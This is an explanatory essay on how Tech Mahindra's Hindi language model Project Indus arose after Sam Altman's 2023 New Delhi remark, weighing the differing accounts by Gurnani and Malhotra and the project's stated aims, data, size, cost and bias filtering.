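# Nikhil Malhotra and the Origins of Project Indus after Sam Altman's 2023 India Remarks

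## What Altman said in June 2023 and what Gurnani accepted

Tech Mahindra, an Indian IT company, built Project Indus, a large language model for Hindi, and released it in mid-2024. C. P. Gurnani, the company's chief executive when the work began, traced the project to an exchange in New Delhi in June 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said there that competing with his company was "totally hopeless", and Gurnani publicly replied that he accepted the challenge. Later accounts differ widely on what the challenge required, so whether the model met it depends on which account is used.

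Gurnani, then 64, was a chemical engineer by training and was known for taking unpopular positions in public. Business Insider India recalled in a profile that he had defended moonlighting when almost every other big Indian IT firm opposed it. Mahindra & Mahindra had earlier put him in charge of Satyam Computers after that company's founder confessed to falsifying its accounts. He has since left Tech Mahindra and co-founded an AI company, AIonOS, according to ET Edge's *CP Gurnani*.

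Nikhil Malhotra, head of Makers Lab, Tech Mahindra's research and development arm, was responsible for turning Gurnani's post into software. When the model came out, Newsweek's *Sam Altman Said India Couldn't Build a ChatGPT Competitor. It Just Did* quoted Malhotra calling it the company's "seminal effort to develop an LLM from the ground up".

### Some terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This training enables it to write and answer questions. Developers measure the training data in tokens and the model's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

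Training usually starts with pre-training. The parameters begin at random values, the network repeatedly predicts the next token across an enormous amount of general text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Fine-tuning is a much shorter run afterwards, on selected material, that adapts the model to a use such as conversation. A foundation model is one that a developer trains once on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. GPT-4, which powered ChatGPT in 2023, is an example.

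For a sense of scale, the Indian startup Sarvam AI launched two models in February 2026. *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reports that the smaller has 30 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 16 trillion tokens.

Building a model from the ground up means pre-training it oneself. It is cheaper to take a model that someone else has pre-trained and fine-tune it on Hindi, for example. Competing with OpenAI is much harder than either, since it means matching the general ability of OpenAI's best model. A team could pre-train a small Hindi model from random starting values and still end up with one far less capable than GPT-4.

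### The exchange in New Delhi

Altman was on a six-nation tour when he spoke with Satyan Gajwani, vice chairman of the media company Times Internet, at an Economic Times event. He also took questions from the audience.

Altman made the remark on Wednesday, 7 June, although Zee News put it on Thursday, 8 June. Phartiyal's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research* (2023) quoted him as speaking at the event on Wednesday and came out on 7 June, so the event cannot have taken place later. The mix-up probably comes from Altman's schedule. Entrepreneur India's *AI Posterboy In Town* (2023) has him with The Economic Times on Wednesday and at a university, IIIT-Delhi, on Thursday. Analytics Drift's *Sam Altman Says His Remarks About Possibility of Indian Model Like ChatGPT* places the exchange at the university in its subheading and at the newspaper's event in its text.

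The question came from Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist who had once run Google's business in India. He praised the country's startups and asked whether Altman saw room for one of them to build foundation models. Business Today's *Anand Mahindra defends OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s statement on India* (2023) has the fullest wording of his next, narrower question, which was where an Indian team of "three super-smart engineers having not 100, but USD 10 million each" could build something substantial. Taken literally, that makes $30 million, but Altman afterwards spoke of $10 million, and most retellings that mention money use his figure.

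NDTV's *ChatGPT Founder Reacts After Tech Mahindra CEO Accepts Dare* (2023) quotes Altman's short answer word for word. He said OpenAI would tell them it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" and that they shouldn't try. Their job, he said, was "to like try anyway". He said he believed both, and finished, "I think it is pretty hopeless."

Altman's last sentence shows that he did think a team like that would lose. His opening makes this sound more like a ritual, in which the leading firm tells newcomers to give up and they are supposed to ignore it.

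Altman had also answered a slightly different question from the one Anandan asked. Anandan wanted to know where a small team could do something that mattered. He never mentioned OpenAI or asked how to beat it, and Altman himself brought up the competition.

### Three versions of the remark

At least three claims have since passed for what Altman said:

- A small team with about $10 million cannot compete with OpenAI at training foundation models. To refute this, such a team would have to match OpenAI's best model on that budget.
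- A small team cannot build a foundation model from the ground up. Any small team that did its own pre-training and got a usable model out of it would refute this, however far the result fell short of GPT-4.
- India cannot build a foundation model. One Indian model would be enough, whoever built it and whatever it cost.

Altman's words support only the claim about competing, which is the most modest of the three and therefore the hardest to refute. He called it hopeless to "compete with us", and a team training a small model for Hindi speakers is not competing with OpenAI.

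It was an understandable mistake to think Altman meant that a small team could not build a model at all. Anandan had asked about startups building foundation models, and "you shouldn't try" is easy to hear as advice against building one. Goyal (2023) took it that way two days later in the news brief *Totally hopeless but it's your job to try*, which reported Altman as calling it hopeless for an Indian startup to try to build such a model.

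The claim about India has much less support. Altman did not use the word "India" in his answer. At the same event, Phartiyal reported, he said that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea". He seems to have had better public services in mind more than a national rival to GPT-4, so the remark is weak evidence of what he thought India could build. Still, someone dismissing the country's prospects would be unlikely to say it.

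Yet the claim about India is the version that spread, partly because of how news outlets printed the question. NDTV left out the engineers and the money, and quoted Anandan asking only where a team from India "should start" to build something substantial. Zee News printed nearly the same sentence with "should start" in brackets, which usually means an editor has added words to bridge a gap. The missing clause contained the budget. Without it, Altman's answer looks like a verdict on Indian teams in general, and both outlets reported it that way. Zee News said he called it hopeless for India to attempt a tool like ChatGPT, and NDTV referred to his "claims that India is not capable" of building one.

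Critics then responded to the version of Altman's remarks they had read. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for electronics and IT, said that Altman did not fully understand India's capabilities, according to Business Today's *'Challenge is on'* (2023). An opinion piece in Fortune (2023) complained that Altman sounded unaware of how much Indian scientists had contributed to recent AI. This may be fair, but it is not relevant to what three engineers can do with $10 million.

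The retelling persisted in 2025, when Wadhwa (2025), in *BREAKING MYTHS ABOUT INDIAS AI CAPABILITIES*, described Altman as bluntly advising Indian engineers not to take on Silicon Valley, and presented Project Indus as the rebuttal. In February 2026, Padmanabhan (2026), in *‘India well positioned to lead and shape AI’, says Sam Altman*, partly restored the budget condition, writing that Altman had dismissed the idea of India building a competitive model "on a modest budget".

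The claim that India cannot build a foundation model is now false. South First (2026) reported that Sarvam had trained its larger model, with 105 billion parameters, from scratch. The Indian government had committed about 2.5 billion rupees in money and computing to the company, according to its Press Information Bureau. Because Sarvam had so much state support, its success is little evidence of what a small team could do alone.

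### Altman's clarifications

On Saturday 10 June, Altman replied to Gurnani on Twitter that people had taken his remark out of context. He wrote that the question "was about competing with us with $10 million", which he still thought would not work, "but i still said try!" He also called it the wrong question. In a second post, he wrote that a better one was "what a startup can do that's never been done before", and that he had no doubt Indian startups would find something.

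Altman was right that the question had mentioned money, which much of the coverage left out. He was less accurate about the competition, which he had brought up himself. The question he now preferred, about what new thing a startup could contribute, is close to what Anandan had originally asked him.

Later that month Anand Mahindra, chairman of Tech Mahindra's parent group, met Altman at the White House and raised the challenge. Mahindra posted afterwards that Altman felt misunderstood and was "far from sceptical about Indian abilities".

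Altman discussed the remark again on 5 February 2025, when he was back in Delhi for a public conversation with the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported results comparable to Western models at a fraction of the cost, and people were asking whether a good model needed billions of dollars. Storyboard18 quoted Altman as saying that his 2023 remark had been about cost, at "a very specific time", and that perhaps people had taken it out of context. He did not withdraw it, and said he still thought that staying at the frontier of pre-training was expensive. But he said developers had since become good at distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. He also thought that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were costly to train but "doable".

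He was less strict in an interview published the next day, in which the editor of the Hindustan Times told him he had once said India was better off not trying to build its own frontier model. In Hindustan Times' *AI Like The Wheel, Fire, Industrial Revolution, Farm Revolution* (2025), Altman did not dispute this, but said the context had been different and that frontier models could now come "at way lower costs". This is hard to reconcile with what he had told Vaishnaw, though his later comments are closer to that stricter position. In February 2026, according to a summary in Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), he said that his remark had been about frontier models, that these had only become more expensive, and that an Indian company with enough funding could build one. He has maintained throughout that a small budget is not enough to compete at the frontier.

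### What Gurnani took up

Gurnani shared a video of the exchange on 9 June. In his post, he wrote that Altman had said it was "pretty hopeless for Indian companies to try and compete with them". He then wrote "From one CEO to another" and "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED". Altman had been talking about three engineers with a small budget competing with OpenAI, but Gurnani's wording covered Indian companies of any size, including his own multinational. Read literally, the post committed Gurnani to competing with OpenAI without the limits on staff and money that had led Altman to call it hopeless.

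That commitment lasted about a day. When Altman explained himself on 10 June, Gurnani replied, "Thank you for clarifying. Point taken" (Dixit, 2023, *'Taken out of context'*). His comments to the press that day did not suggest that he had a foundation model in mind either. He listed systems Tech Mahindra already had: Storicool, an automatic content-writing platform from around 2015–16; a Makers Lab chatbot from 2016; and a suite of generative AI tools for business customers (Dixit, 2023, *Sam Altman says 'hopeless' for India to train ChatGPT-like AI*). He was defending the company's record in AI and mentioned no plan to pre-train a model.

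By 14 June Gurnani had posted again. "Yes, the CHALLENGE IS ON!", he wrote in the longer text that Pawar reproduced in *Tech Mahindra CEO Accepts Sam Altman’s Challenge To Build Indian ChatGPT*. He called it "a challenge to ourselves" to push technology forward for the sake of nation building, "not one-upmanship or competition or headline hunting". He said Tech Mahindra's AI think tank was already at work and would join with universities and the government to transform India "one industry at a time". The post still did not mention a language model, a budget or a date.

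Within a week of accepting a challenge to compete, Gurnani said that competition was not the point. This dropped the only one of the three claims that Altman had made. Gurnani could still show that Tech Mahindra, or India, was able to build a model from the ground up, and his talk of nation building suggests he meant India. A year later he settled on India. He told a conference in Bangalore that Altman had said "India will never be able to have an LLM", and that Tech Mahindra had now produced one for under $5 million. Altman had not made the claim about India, which is the easiest of the three to refute.

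## How Malhotra says the project began

In an early 2024 interview with Analytics India Magazine, a technology publication, Malhotra described how the project began. He said he had come back from the United States and spoken to Gurnani, and "the whole idea revolved around how to start the language revolution". According to the magazine, work began in June 2023. India already had translation systems, such as the government's Bhashini, but Malhotra said the country had no foundation model.

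The magazine's writer brings Altman into this account by commenting that Gurnani "took Sam Altman's words a little too seriously". Malhotra's own quotes are about language and don't make clear whether he or Gurnani first suggested building a model, though the writer's description of Malhotra as "roped in" makes it sound like Gurnani's idea.

The trip to the United States is hard to date. In Tech Mahindra's *Happy 6th Birthday, Makers Lab* (2020), Gurnani recalled that Malhotra had returned from the US in 2014, when the company invited him to start the lab. If Malhotra meant that return, his language revolution would have begun nine years before Altman's remark. But the magazine connected his story to Gurnani's reaction to Altman, so he more likely meant a trip in 2023.

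### BHAML

Makers Lab already had a language project when Altman visited Delhi. BHAML, short for Bharat Markup Language (Bharat is a Hindi name for India), lets children write the code for a web page in their own language instead of English. According to Mahindra's *Think Coding in Your Native Language* (2023), published a month before Altman's remark, the student types into an editor that produces a BHAML file and a version in HTML, the standard code for web pages, which any browser can open. By then the editor worked in 11 Indian languages, and more than 50,000 students used it regularly.

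BHAML converts a fixed set of commands from Hindi into HTML. This does not require a neural network trained on billions of words, so Analytics India Magazine's description of BHAML as a language model is misleading. Little of the software is likely to have been useful for Indus. Global Atlanta reported in February 2025 that Tech Mahindra was "building off" BHAML as it extended Indus to more languages, but did not explain what technology the two shared.

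They did share an aim that Malhotra had held for years. In February 2021, Sharma's *Learning to code in the mother tongue* quoted him as wanting students to code "in their own language, in their own way". The Free Press Journal's *Tech Mahindra launches first of its kind ‘Meta Village’ to gamify learning* reported that in April 2022 Makers Lab launched a digital copy of a village in Maharashtra on the gaming platform Roblox, where children could learn BHAML. Two months later, in Brand Finance's *Tech Mahindra* (2022), Malhotra described an app that let small farmers manage loans and assets by voice in 12 local languages. Tech Mahindra later proposed farming and rural finance as two of the main uses for Indus.

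Tech Mahindra's biography, *Nikhil Malhotra*, lists among his "long-standing visions" the wish "to enable machines to talk in the local Indian dialects". The biography mentions the launch of Indus, so the company wrote it afterwards, and it had an interest in presenting the project as a long-held ambition. The earlier projects make it believable that Malhotra had long wanted machines to speak Indian languages, but they are weaker evidence that he had dialects in mind. BHAML's 11 languages were major ones such as Hindi, Tamil and Bangla, although Sharma reported that the team hoped eventually to cover more than 1,600.

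### Gurnani's version

Gurnani described a faster sequence of events in a keynote at the MachineCon GCC Summit in Bangalore on 28 June 2024. Newsweek quoted him as saying, "I spoke to my chief innovation officer that time at Tech Mahindra", and then, "Six hours later, he says I have a plan." According to Newsweek, he also said the company developed the model within five months.

The officer was almost certainly Malhotra, whom Brand Finance had introduced by that title in 2022. It is less clear whether Gurnani named him on stage, because Newsweek's quotation has an ellipsis just after "Tech Mahindra", where a name could have stood. Jindal (2024), in *Inside India’s Most Powerful GCC Summit*, covered the same speech for the event host's newsletter and did not mention the conversation. The two reporters also worded Gurnani's sentence about the project's cost differently, so at least one did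 not transcribe it exactly.

Jindal reported a joke by Gurnani, who said that a year earlier he had taken on "two challenges, losing weight and creating an Indic LLM", and that he would rather not discuss the weight. The joke makes his original promise more specific than it was, since none of his known statements from June 2023 mentioned a plan for a language model. If Malhotra had produced such a plan within six hours of the "challenge accepted" post, Gurnani may have kept quiet about it. But the conversation is undated and may have taken place some days later.

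Gurnani and Malhotra both say the project began with a conversation between them. Gurnani says it was about answering Altman, while Malhotra says it was about language. They could easily be describing the same conversation, each remembering the part that mattered more to him.

### From the challenge to the launch

The main dates, some of them approximate, are:

- 9 June 2023: Gurnani posts "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED". Work on the model starts later that month, if Analytics India Magazine's dating is right.
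- 21 August 2023: Gurnani announces Project Indus on X, formerly Twitter. In the post, which Social Nation reproduced, he asks the public for *bhasha daan*, a donation of language.
- About September 2023: Malhotra tells Analytics India Magazine that the first model should have 7 billion parameters. The company gives no launch date.
- About October 2023: Malhotra says that the team has "started constructing the model" and will probably release it at the end of December or the start of January.
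- 19 December 2023: Gurnani retires as chief executive, and Mohit Joshi succeeds him.
- By early 2024: Tech Mahindra's staff are testing a version with 539 million parameters. The company promises an open-source release in February.
- 28 June 2024: Tech Mahindra launches the model for Hindi and what it counts as more than 37 dialects.

The October promise comes from Analytics India Magazine's *Tech Mahindra to Launch OpenAI Rival 'Project Indus' Early Next Year*, which relayed an interview Malhotra gave to the Economic Times. The February date appeared on Tech Mahindra's own project page, *The Indus Project*. The launch came almost six months after the first date and four months after the second.

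Finding enough data seems to have been the main difficulty. Malhotra said in the October interview that a model with 7 billion parameters would need at least 100 billion tokens, and that he could find no more than about 2.8 billion in Hindi. The public appeal brought in 1,500 voice samples in the first two days, but interest then faded and the total reached only 6,000. Malhotra sent teams to several northern states to collect speech in person, and the company held a camp at its Hyderabad campus where employees contributed. His team also translated existing datasets into Hindi. Malhotra told Analytics India Magazine in early 2024 that the training had taken only four to five days on about 48 graphics processors belonging to C-DAC, a government computing centre.

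Gurnani's figure of five months is too short for the whole project. The launch came a little over ten months after the public announcement and about a year after the reported start of work. The figure must leave out either the early data collection or the work that followed the internal test. The period from October, when the team had begun building the model, to the test version of early 2024 might have lasted about five months. But development continued after that test, since Intel (2025) later described a model with 1.2 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the test version had.

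Gurnani may have been remembering the planned schedule. Malhotra first promised a release between four and five months after Gurnani's August announcement, and Gurnani left before that release date had passed. This is a guess, because Newsweek did not report when his five months began or ended.

When Gurnani accepted Altman's challenge, he had about six months left in the job, so someone else would probably have to finish the work. Tech Mahindra had already announced his retirement date when it named Joshi as his successor, which Staffing Industry Analysts' *Tech Mahindra moves ahead with new CEO as Gurnani retires* dates to 11 March 2023.

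### The main reason, according to Malhotra in 2026

In February 2026, Malhotra credited Altman with a much larger part in the project's origins. He told the technology outlet Digit that Altman's challenge had been the main reason for the project. The interview took place at the India AI Impact Summit, where Tech Mahindra was exhibiting a version of Indus for education.

He described the project differently in 2023. A few weeks after the August announcement, he told Analytics India Magazine that the model would represent neglected languages and help preserve them, and that the company's customers could benefit from the techniques. The magazine did not report any mention of Altman. Malhotra also said the team had not yet considered a chat interface like ChatGPT's. That would be odd if the project's main purpose were to answer the head of OpenAI. Altman also did not come up when Malhotra explained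 the project to Intel for a case study in February 2025.

Malhotra's earlier statements deserve more weight as evidence of his thinking in 2023 because he made them that year. By 2026 the story of the dare had been circulating for more than two years, and Altman was discussing the remark again that February. Still, Malhotra had reasons to leave Altman out in 2023. Gurnani had publicly accepted Altman's clarification and said that the effort was not about one-upmanship. The company was also asking strangers to donate recordings of their speech, and preserving their dialect was a better reason to give them than winning an argument on Twitter.

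The statements conflict less if "main reason" meant what prompted the team to start the project when it did, rather than what the team hoped to achieve. Altman's remark fits that reading well, since both men's accounts put the start of the project soon after it. The remark does much less to explain why the team chose Hindi and dozens of small dialects.

Malhotra told Intel that Indus was also "a beacon to the world", showing that a big IT services company could build a model from the ground up without basing it on ChatGPT or Meta's Llama. Wanting to prove this may explain why the team trained its own model. Preserving dialects does not obviously require one, because a team can fine-tune an existing model on dialect data. Malhotra did not mention Altman here, but this aim is close to the challenge as Gurnani later retold it.

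### Would it have happened anyway?

There is some evidence that Makers Lab was not working towards a large language model before June 2023. A year earlier, Malhotra described its work to Brand Finance as covering the metaverse, quantum computing, drug discovery and self-driving vehicles. He mentioned research to complement existing AI techniques for language, but no plan to train a model. ChatGPT had not yet come out, so the omission is not surprising. The May 2023 plans for BHAML, the lab's best-known language project, are stronger evidence because ChatGPT had been available for about six months by then. Mahindra listed more Indian languages, French, Dutch, Maori and further programming languages such as C++, but no language model.

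Many Indian developers were already building models for Indian languages without having publicly accepted a challenge from Altman. By early 2024, Analytics India Magazine cited versions of Llama for Kannada, Tamil, Telugu and Odia, as well as OpenHathi, Sarvam's model for Hindi and English. Malhotra named BharatGPT as another model that its developers had built from scratch. Tech Mahindra had a research lab, experience with chatbots and a lab director who cared about Indian languages, so it would have had good reason to join them even without Altman's challenge.

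The project also outlasted Gurnani's time as chief executive. His successor, Joshi, had not accepted any challenge from Altman, yet the company continued the work for another six months and launched the model under him. TelecomLive's *Tech Mahindra launches AI model in 38 Indian languages and dialects* quoted the chief executive as saying the objective was "to preserve India's rich language diversity and dialects". The launch announcement, Mahindra (2024), does not mention Altman. This shows that the company could justify the work without Altman. It is weaker evidence that it would have started without him, because by December 2023 it had a team, a partly built model and a public promise to keep.

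Without Altman's remark, Tech Mahindra would probably still have produced a Hindi language model, but later, and quite possibly by fine-tuning someone else's. The remark gave Gurnani a public commitment to honour and only six months to get the work going. Malhotra already had a use for such a model, and Gurnani's support made it easier to send teams into villages and ask the whole company for recordings.

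## What Malhotra said the project was for

Malhotra has given six main reasons for building Indus. In his first interview about it, a few weeks after the August 2023 announcement, he said that India had no foundation model, that one would help preserve neglected languages, and that Tech Mahindra and its customers would benefit. In early 2024 he added that it would serve people who don't speak English. In Intel's February 2025 case study, after the model was finished, he added that India should produce AI and that an IT services company could set an example.

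### The missing foundation model

In the 2023 interview with Analytics India Magazine, Malhotra acknowledged the work of Bhashini and of AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, but said that "a foundation model still needs to be developed". He thought a foundation model would suit healthcare, retail and tourism because it would be more versatile than a translation system. By early 2024 he was also contrasting Indus with other Indian models, saying that most of them either adapted Llama or relied on access to someone else's model.

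He was largely right about the gap. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) found that only 28 of more than 400 models were usable in Indian languages. Developers had trained ten of the 28 specifically for those languages. One of the ten was MuRIL, which Google's Indian research lab had pre-trained from scratch, but it analyses text and does not write it. Malhotra also complained that some developers would not reveal what they had built on. The review gives him some support, because it describes Sarvam's OpenHathi as pre-trained from scratch in one passage and as fine-tuned from Llama in another.

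But the gap alone did not justify pre-training a new model. Malhotra needed a benefit that adapting an existing one could not provide. A fine-tuned Llama is versatile too, and if it answers Hindi questions well, its users lose nothing by having a model that Meta pre-trained. Indus is also less versatile than Malhotra hoped. In 2023 he gave filling in blanks as an example of what such a model could do, but according to the model card, the description Makers Lab published with Indus, the model cannot be used for that.

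### Preserving dialects

Preserving dialects is the aim Malhotra has repeated most consistently. He told Intel that the team's "first principle" was to include the dialects in order to preserve them. In early 2024 he said most of the dialects were on the endangered list, but a year later he said some were.

Malhotra argued that global technology companies handle India's main languages well but leave out its dialects. His argument is supported by data from Wikipedia, where Hindi accounts for 0.256% of articles and Bhojpuri for 0.014%, about an eighteenth as much, according to Vaidya and colleagues. Developers commonly train models on Wikipedia, so the training data contain very little Bhojpuri.

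The reported number of dialects varies. In 2023, Malhotra's team planned for 40. Rediff's launch report, *Tech Mahindra Launches Indic Language LLM 'Project Indus'*, gave "37+". Malhotra later told Intel that Hindi had "42-plus" dialects, of which Indus covered 37.

Some of these "dialects" are officially separate languages, including Maithili, which is one of the 22 languages India's constitution recognises. Bhojpuri is not on that list, and the census counts its speakers under Hindi, although linguists usually group it with Maithili. Calling all of them dialects of Hindi is therefore contestable, and awkward for a project meant to protect them.

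The model card lists only four language codes, for Hindi, Bhojpuri, Maithili and Dogri. Dogri is also on the constitution's list, so two of the three additions to Hindi are separate languages by India's official standard. The card's list of codes is probably incomplete, because its text mentions 37 dialects and, according to that text, the team collected data in Magahi and Braj Bhasha, which have their own codes. The card gives no test results for any dialect, so the figure of 37 is better evidence of what the team tried to collect than of what the model can handle.

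Even a model fluent in all 37 might not preserve them, because a language survives when people speak it to their children. If the aim is to keep a record, a public archive of recordings and digitised books would do that more directly. Malhotra hoped to serve languages with only 100,000 to 200,000 speakers, but those are likely to have the least text to train a model on. He told Intel that village elders worried about "giving away their language".

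The best reply is that if a bank's phone line works in Bhojpuri, its customers have one less reason to switch to Hindi. But a bank will only use the model if it is good enough at Bhojpuri.

### People who don't speak English

Malhotra told Analytics India Magazine in early 2024 that the 80% of Indians who do not speak English could now communicate too. The figure is plausible, but those people are excluded only if existing models work badly in their languages.

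The best models already handled standard Hindi well. *MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested 42 models in 11 languages on multiple-choice questions from more than 1,500 Indian exams. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 78.6% correctly in Hindi and 81.8% in English. Sarvam-1, a small Indian model, answered 33.1% correctly in Hindi, where guessing would get about 25%. Vaidya and colleagues also placed Hindi among the Indian languages that models handle best, though they found a significant gap between English and Indian languages overall. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, a month before Indus, and the leading models of 2026 are probably at least as good at Hindi.

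Tech Mahindra still maintains that foreign models fall short. Prabhjinder Bedi, one of its executives, wrote in its *Linguistic and Digital Equity Through AI* that Indus achieves 92% accuracy in Hindi against a "global benchmark" of 70%. Bedi didn't name the test or the models compared, so the figures can't be compared with MILU's. The case for Indus is better for people who speak a dialect, or who need to talk to a phone because they cannot easily type, but MILU's written exam questions don't test dialects or speech.

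In 2023 the magazine's writer, not Malhotra, also made an argument about cost. OpenAI charges developers by the token, and its older models broke Hindi into many more tokens than English. The difference comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary built from sample text. If most of the sample is English, common English words get one token each, while Hindi words are split into several. Researchers call the average number of tokens per word fertility, and *Evaluating Tokenizer Performance of Large Language Models Across Official Indian Languages* (2024) gives 1.0 as the ideal.

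A worked example shows how much the cost has changed. In *Exploring the New Frontier of AI*, a comparison of OpenAI's tokenizers, a Hindi sample averaged 2,090 tokens on GPT-4 and 655 on GPT-4o. Suppose a developer pays $10 per million tokens, a round number chosen for illustration, and processes a thousand texts of that length:

- With GPT-4's tokenizer, the Hindi texts cost $20.90.
- With GPT-4o's tokenizer, they cost $6.55.
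- In English, they would cost roughly $2.60 to $4.65.

The English estimate uses a finding in HackerNoon's *Efficient Multilingual Tokenizers for SUTRA* that languages such as Hindi, Gujarati and Tamil took 4.5 to 8 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4 and similar models. The comparison is rough because that paper promotes a rival tokenizer and used different texts. On these numbers, the tokens needed for Hindi fell from between 4.5 and 8 times the English count to between about 1.4 and 2.5 times.

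The improvement has lasted. GPT-5 uses the newer tokenizer, which has twice the vocabulary of GPT-4's, according to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*. *Is Sanskrit the Most Token-Efficient Language?* (2026) found that Google's latest Gemini tokenizer had also significantly reduced the bias against other languages. So the cost argument was good when Tech Mahindra announced Indus but much weaker by the launch. Indus has its own Hindi tokenizer, with a vocabulary of 32,300, but a company running the model itself pays for a machine and electricity, so the model's small size probably saves more than its tokenizer does.

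### What the company stood to gain

Malhotra was open about the commercial motive from the start. In 2023 he said that Tech Mahindra stood to benefit as a forerunner and could use techniques from the project for its customers. At the launch he talked about helping "enterprises to scale at speed". He did not mention endangered dialects in the part of his statement that Rediff published.

His most specific example is Mahindra Finance, a sister company that lends to low-income customers, many of whom send queries in Hindi or a dialect. It is unclear how far the company had got with using Indus by February 2025. Malhotra told Intel, "We're using Indus now to automate many tasks", but the summary of the same case study says group companies were "looking to potentially use it". By 2026 Bedi was claiming 3.8 million queries a month from banking, healthcare and government organisations. If that is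 accurate, customers are getting some use out of the model, though Bedi did not break the number down.

The newsletter ProductGeeks reported that the head of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company, saw no huge advantage in building one's own LLM. A services company can offer each client whichever model suits the job. A lender, for example, needs a model that gets loan terms right, and the Indus model card warns that the model may produce plausible but inaccurate information.

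What the staff learned is the better defence of the investment. Tech Mahindra went on to build a model for Indonesia, so the experience had some value beyond Indus.

Malhotra called Indus "a beacon to the world", a claim about what an IT services company could do. The technical feat was modest by 2025 standards. Makers Lab based Indus on the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and the largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than Indus has. But most of Malhotra's rivals weren't trying to build a model, and following a published design still takes people who can collect the data and run the training.

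### Producing AI without graphics processors

Malhotra told Intel that his team's philosophy was "making India the producer, and not just consumer, of technology". He had said something similar in early 2024, when he urged Indian researchers to define new algorithms and lead the trend. In 2025 he added that this could "only be done with frugality". Many Indian companies and young developers can't afford graphics processors, so a model for these users has to run on an ordinary computer.

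Indus's small size makes this possible. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, its 1.2 billion parameters need about 2.4 gigabytes of memory, which most laptops can spare. The 7 billion parameters that Malhotra planned in 2023 would have needed 14 gigabytes. Intel measured Indus generating about 34 tokens a second on its Xeon processors, which is faster than most people read.

Intel sells those processors, and its case study is marketing. The Xeon is a chip for servers, not for what Malhotra called "a typical PC". Intel also tested Indus on what it calls AI PCs, but these have their own graphics processors. The modest hardware needs apply only to running the model, since the team trained it on C-DAC's Nvidia graphics processors.

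In 2023 Malhotra wanted a model almost six times as large as the one the team eventually built. He described access to computing as a key challenge, and he was also short of Hindi text. Intel's case study says the team deliberately limited the model's size so that small businesses could use it. That may be true of the final decision, but the team probably had to keep the model small before it chose to. The reason for its size doesn't make the model less useful to someone with a cheap computer.

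### Self-reliance and other countries' biases

Malhotra has defined self-reliance in AI as having one's own infrastructure and control of the algorithms. Indus comes closer to meeting the second criterion, because Tech Mahindra has the model's parameters and tokenizer, and nobody can withdraw them. The infrastructure was only partly Indian, since the government owned the computing centre but the chips inside it were American.

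By 2025 he was calling Indus "our sovereign LLM for India" in Analytics Insight's *Building Sovereign Systems, Responsible AI Teams, & Leading IndiaAI's Next Wave*. In the same interview he said that companies could approach sovereign AI by building a model from the ground up or by customising a global one. This is a sensible view, but it weakens his case for pre-training, because if a customised Llama can count as sovereign, India did not need Indus to have a sovereign model.

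He also told Intel that he wanted national models because each country has its own cultural biases and "doesn't want another country's biases projected into their AI conversations". The MILU tests provide some evidence of a problem, since models did worse on Indian arts, humanities, law and governance than on science and engineering. Fine-tuning for Indian languages did not solve this, as the models fine-tuned that way scored only slightly better than guessing.

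Indus also absorbed foreign influence. To get enough text, the team translated part of the Pile, a large English dataset, into Hindi, which leaves most of the original assumptions in place. The Indian material had its own leanings. It came from big Hindi newspapers and from sources such as *Mann Ki Baat*, the prime minister's monthly radio programme, which the model card describes as culturally significant. A Hindi-speaking critic of the government might consider the result biased.

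### The bias tool

The team tried to remove harmful bias from its data. In 2023 Malhotra promised to use both human annotation and automatic techniques to deal with "racial, ethnic, or gender bias, etc." By early 2024 people had annotated about 70,000 to 80,000 sentences, and the team had used these to build a tool that identifies nine types of bias in running text. According to the model card, the team used this tool, called the Bias Removal Toolkit, to detect and remove biased language before training. The team also deleted personal information such as mobile numbers.

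At 20 tokens each, the 80,000 labelled sentences come to 1.6 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the 22 billion used in pre-training. A small sample is normal when a program learns from labelled examples and applies the pattern to everything else. But the result depends on how well the program generalises, and Makers Lab's card includes no error rate. Analytics India Magazine did not list the nine types. Caste and religion would be the obvious ones to check for in India, and Malhotra named neither in 2023.

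Filtering also applies only to the training data. A model can still produce a slur or a stereotype from text that looked harmless sentence by sentence, and Indus may do so, according to its card. The card includes no test for harmful answers. Malhotra proposed using the model to advise farmers on pesticides, and filtering doesn't stop it from giving them the wrong advice. The card also lacks two good measures that he recommended to organisations in 2025, bias detection metrics and how quickly they correct a model whose performance drifts.

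### Build models or use them

Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the IT services company Infosys, has argued against building Indian LLMs. In May 2024, a month before the Indus launch, he said that India was "not in the arms race to build the next LLM" and should leave that to people with capital, according to Inc42's *India Needs To Prioritise Citizen-First AI Models, Says Nandan Nilekani*. He wanted Indians to use existing models to build applications for health, education and government. In December 2024, he said in Business Today's *'If India has $50 billion to spend...'* that foundation models were "not the best use of your money" and that India should spend on computing infrastructure instead.

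Those remarks were a response to Manish Gupta, the director of Google Research India, who had argued a month earlier that Nilekani was ignoring his own example. When Nilekani led Aadhaar, India's national identity system, he began with the foundations rather than the uses. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because India can download another country's language model but could not have borrowed another country's identity register.

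In *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models*, published in Outlook Business, Naveen Ashish and Jaijit Bhattacharya answered Nilekani on cost, arguing that better methods had made small, focused models affordable. Some of these methods make pre-training cheaper. But two of their main examples, distillation and low-cost fine-tuning, start from a large model that someone has already trained, which is close to what Nilekani recommends.

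Nilekani's point about money hardly applies to Indus, because Gurnani put its cost at under $5 million, less than a ten-thousandth of the $50 billion Nilekani had in mind. His point about usefulness does apply, since a farmer who wants advice in Hindi has no reason to care who pre-trained the model.

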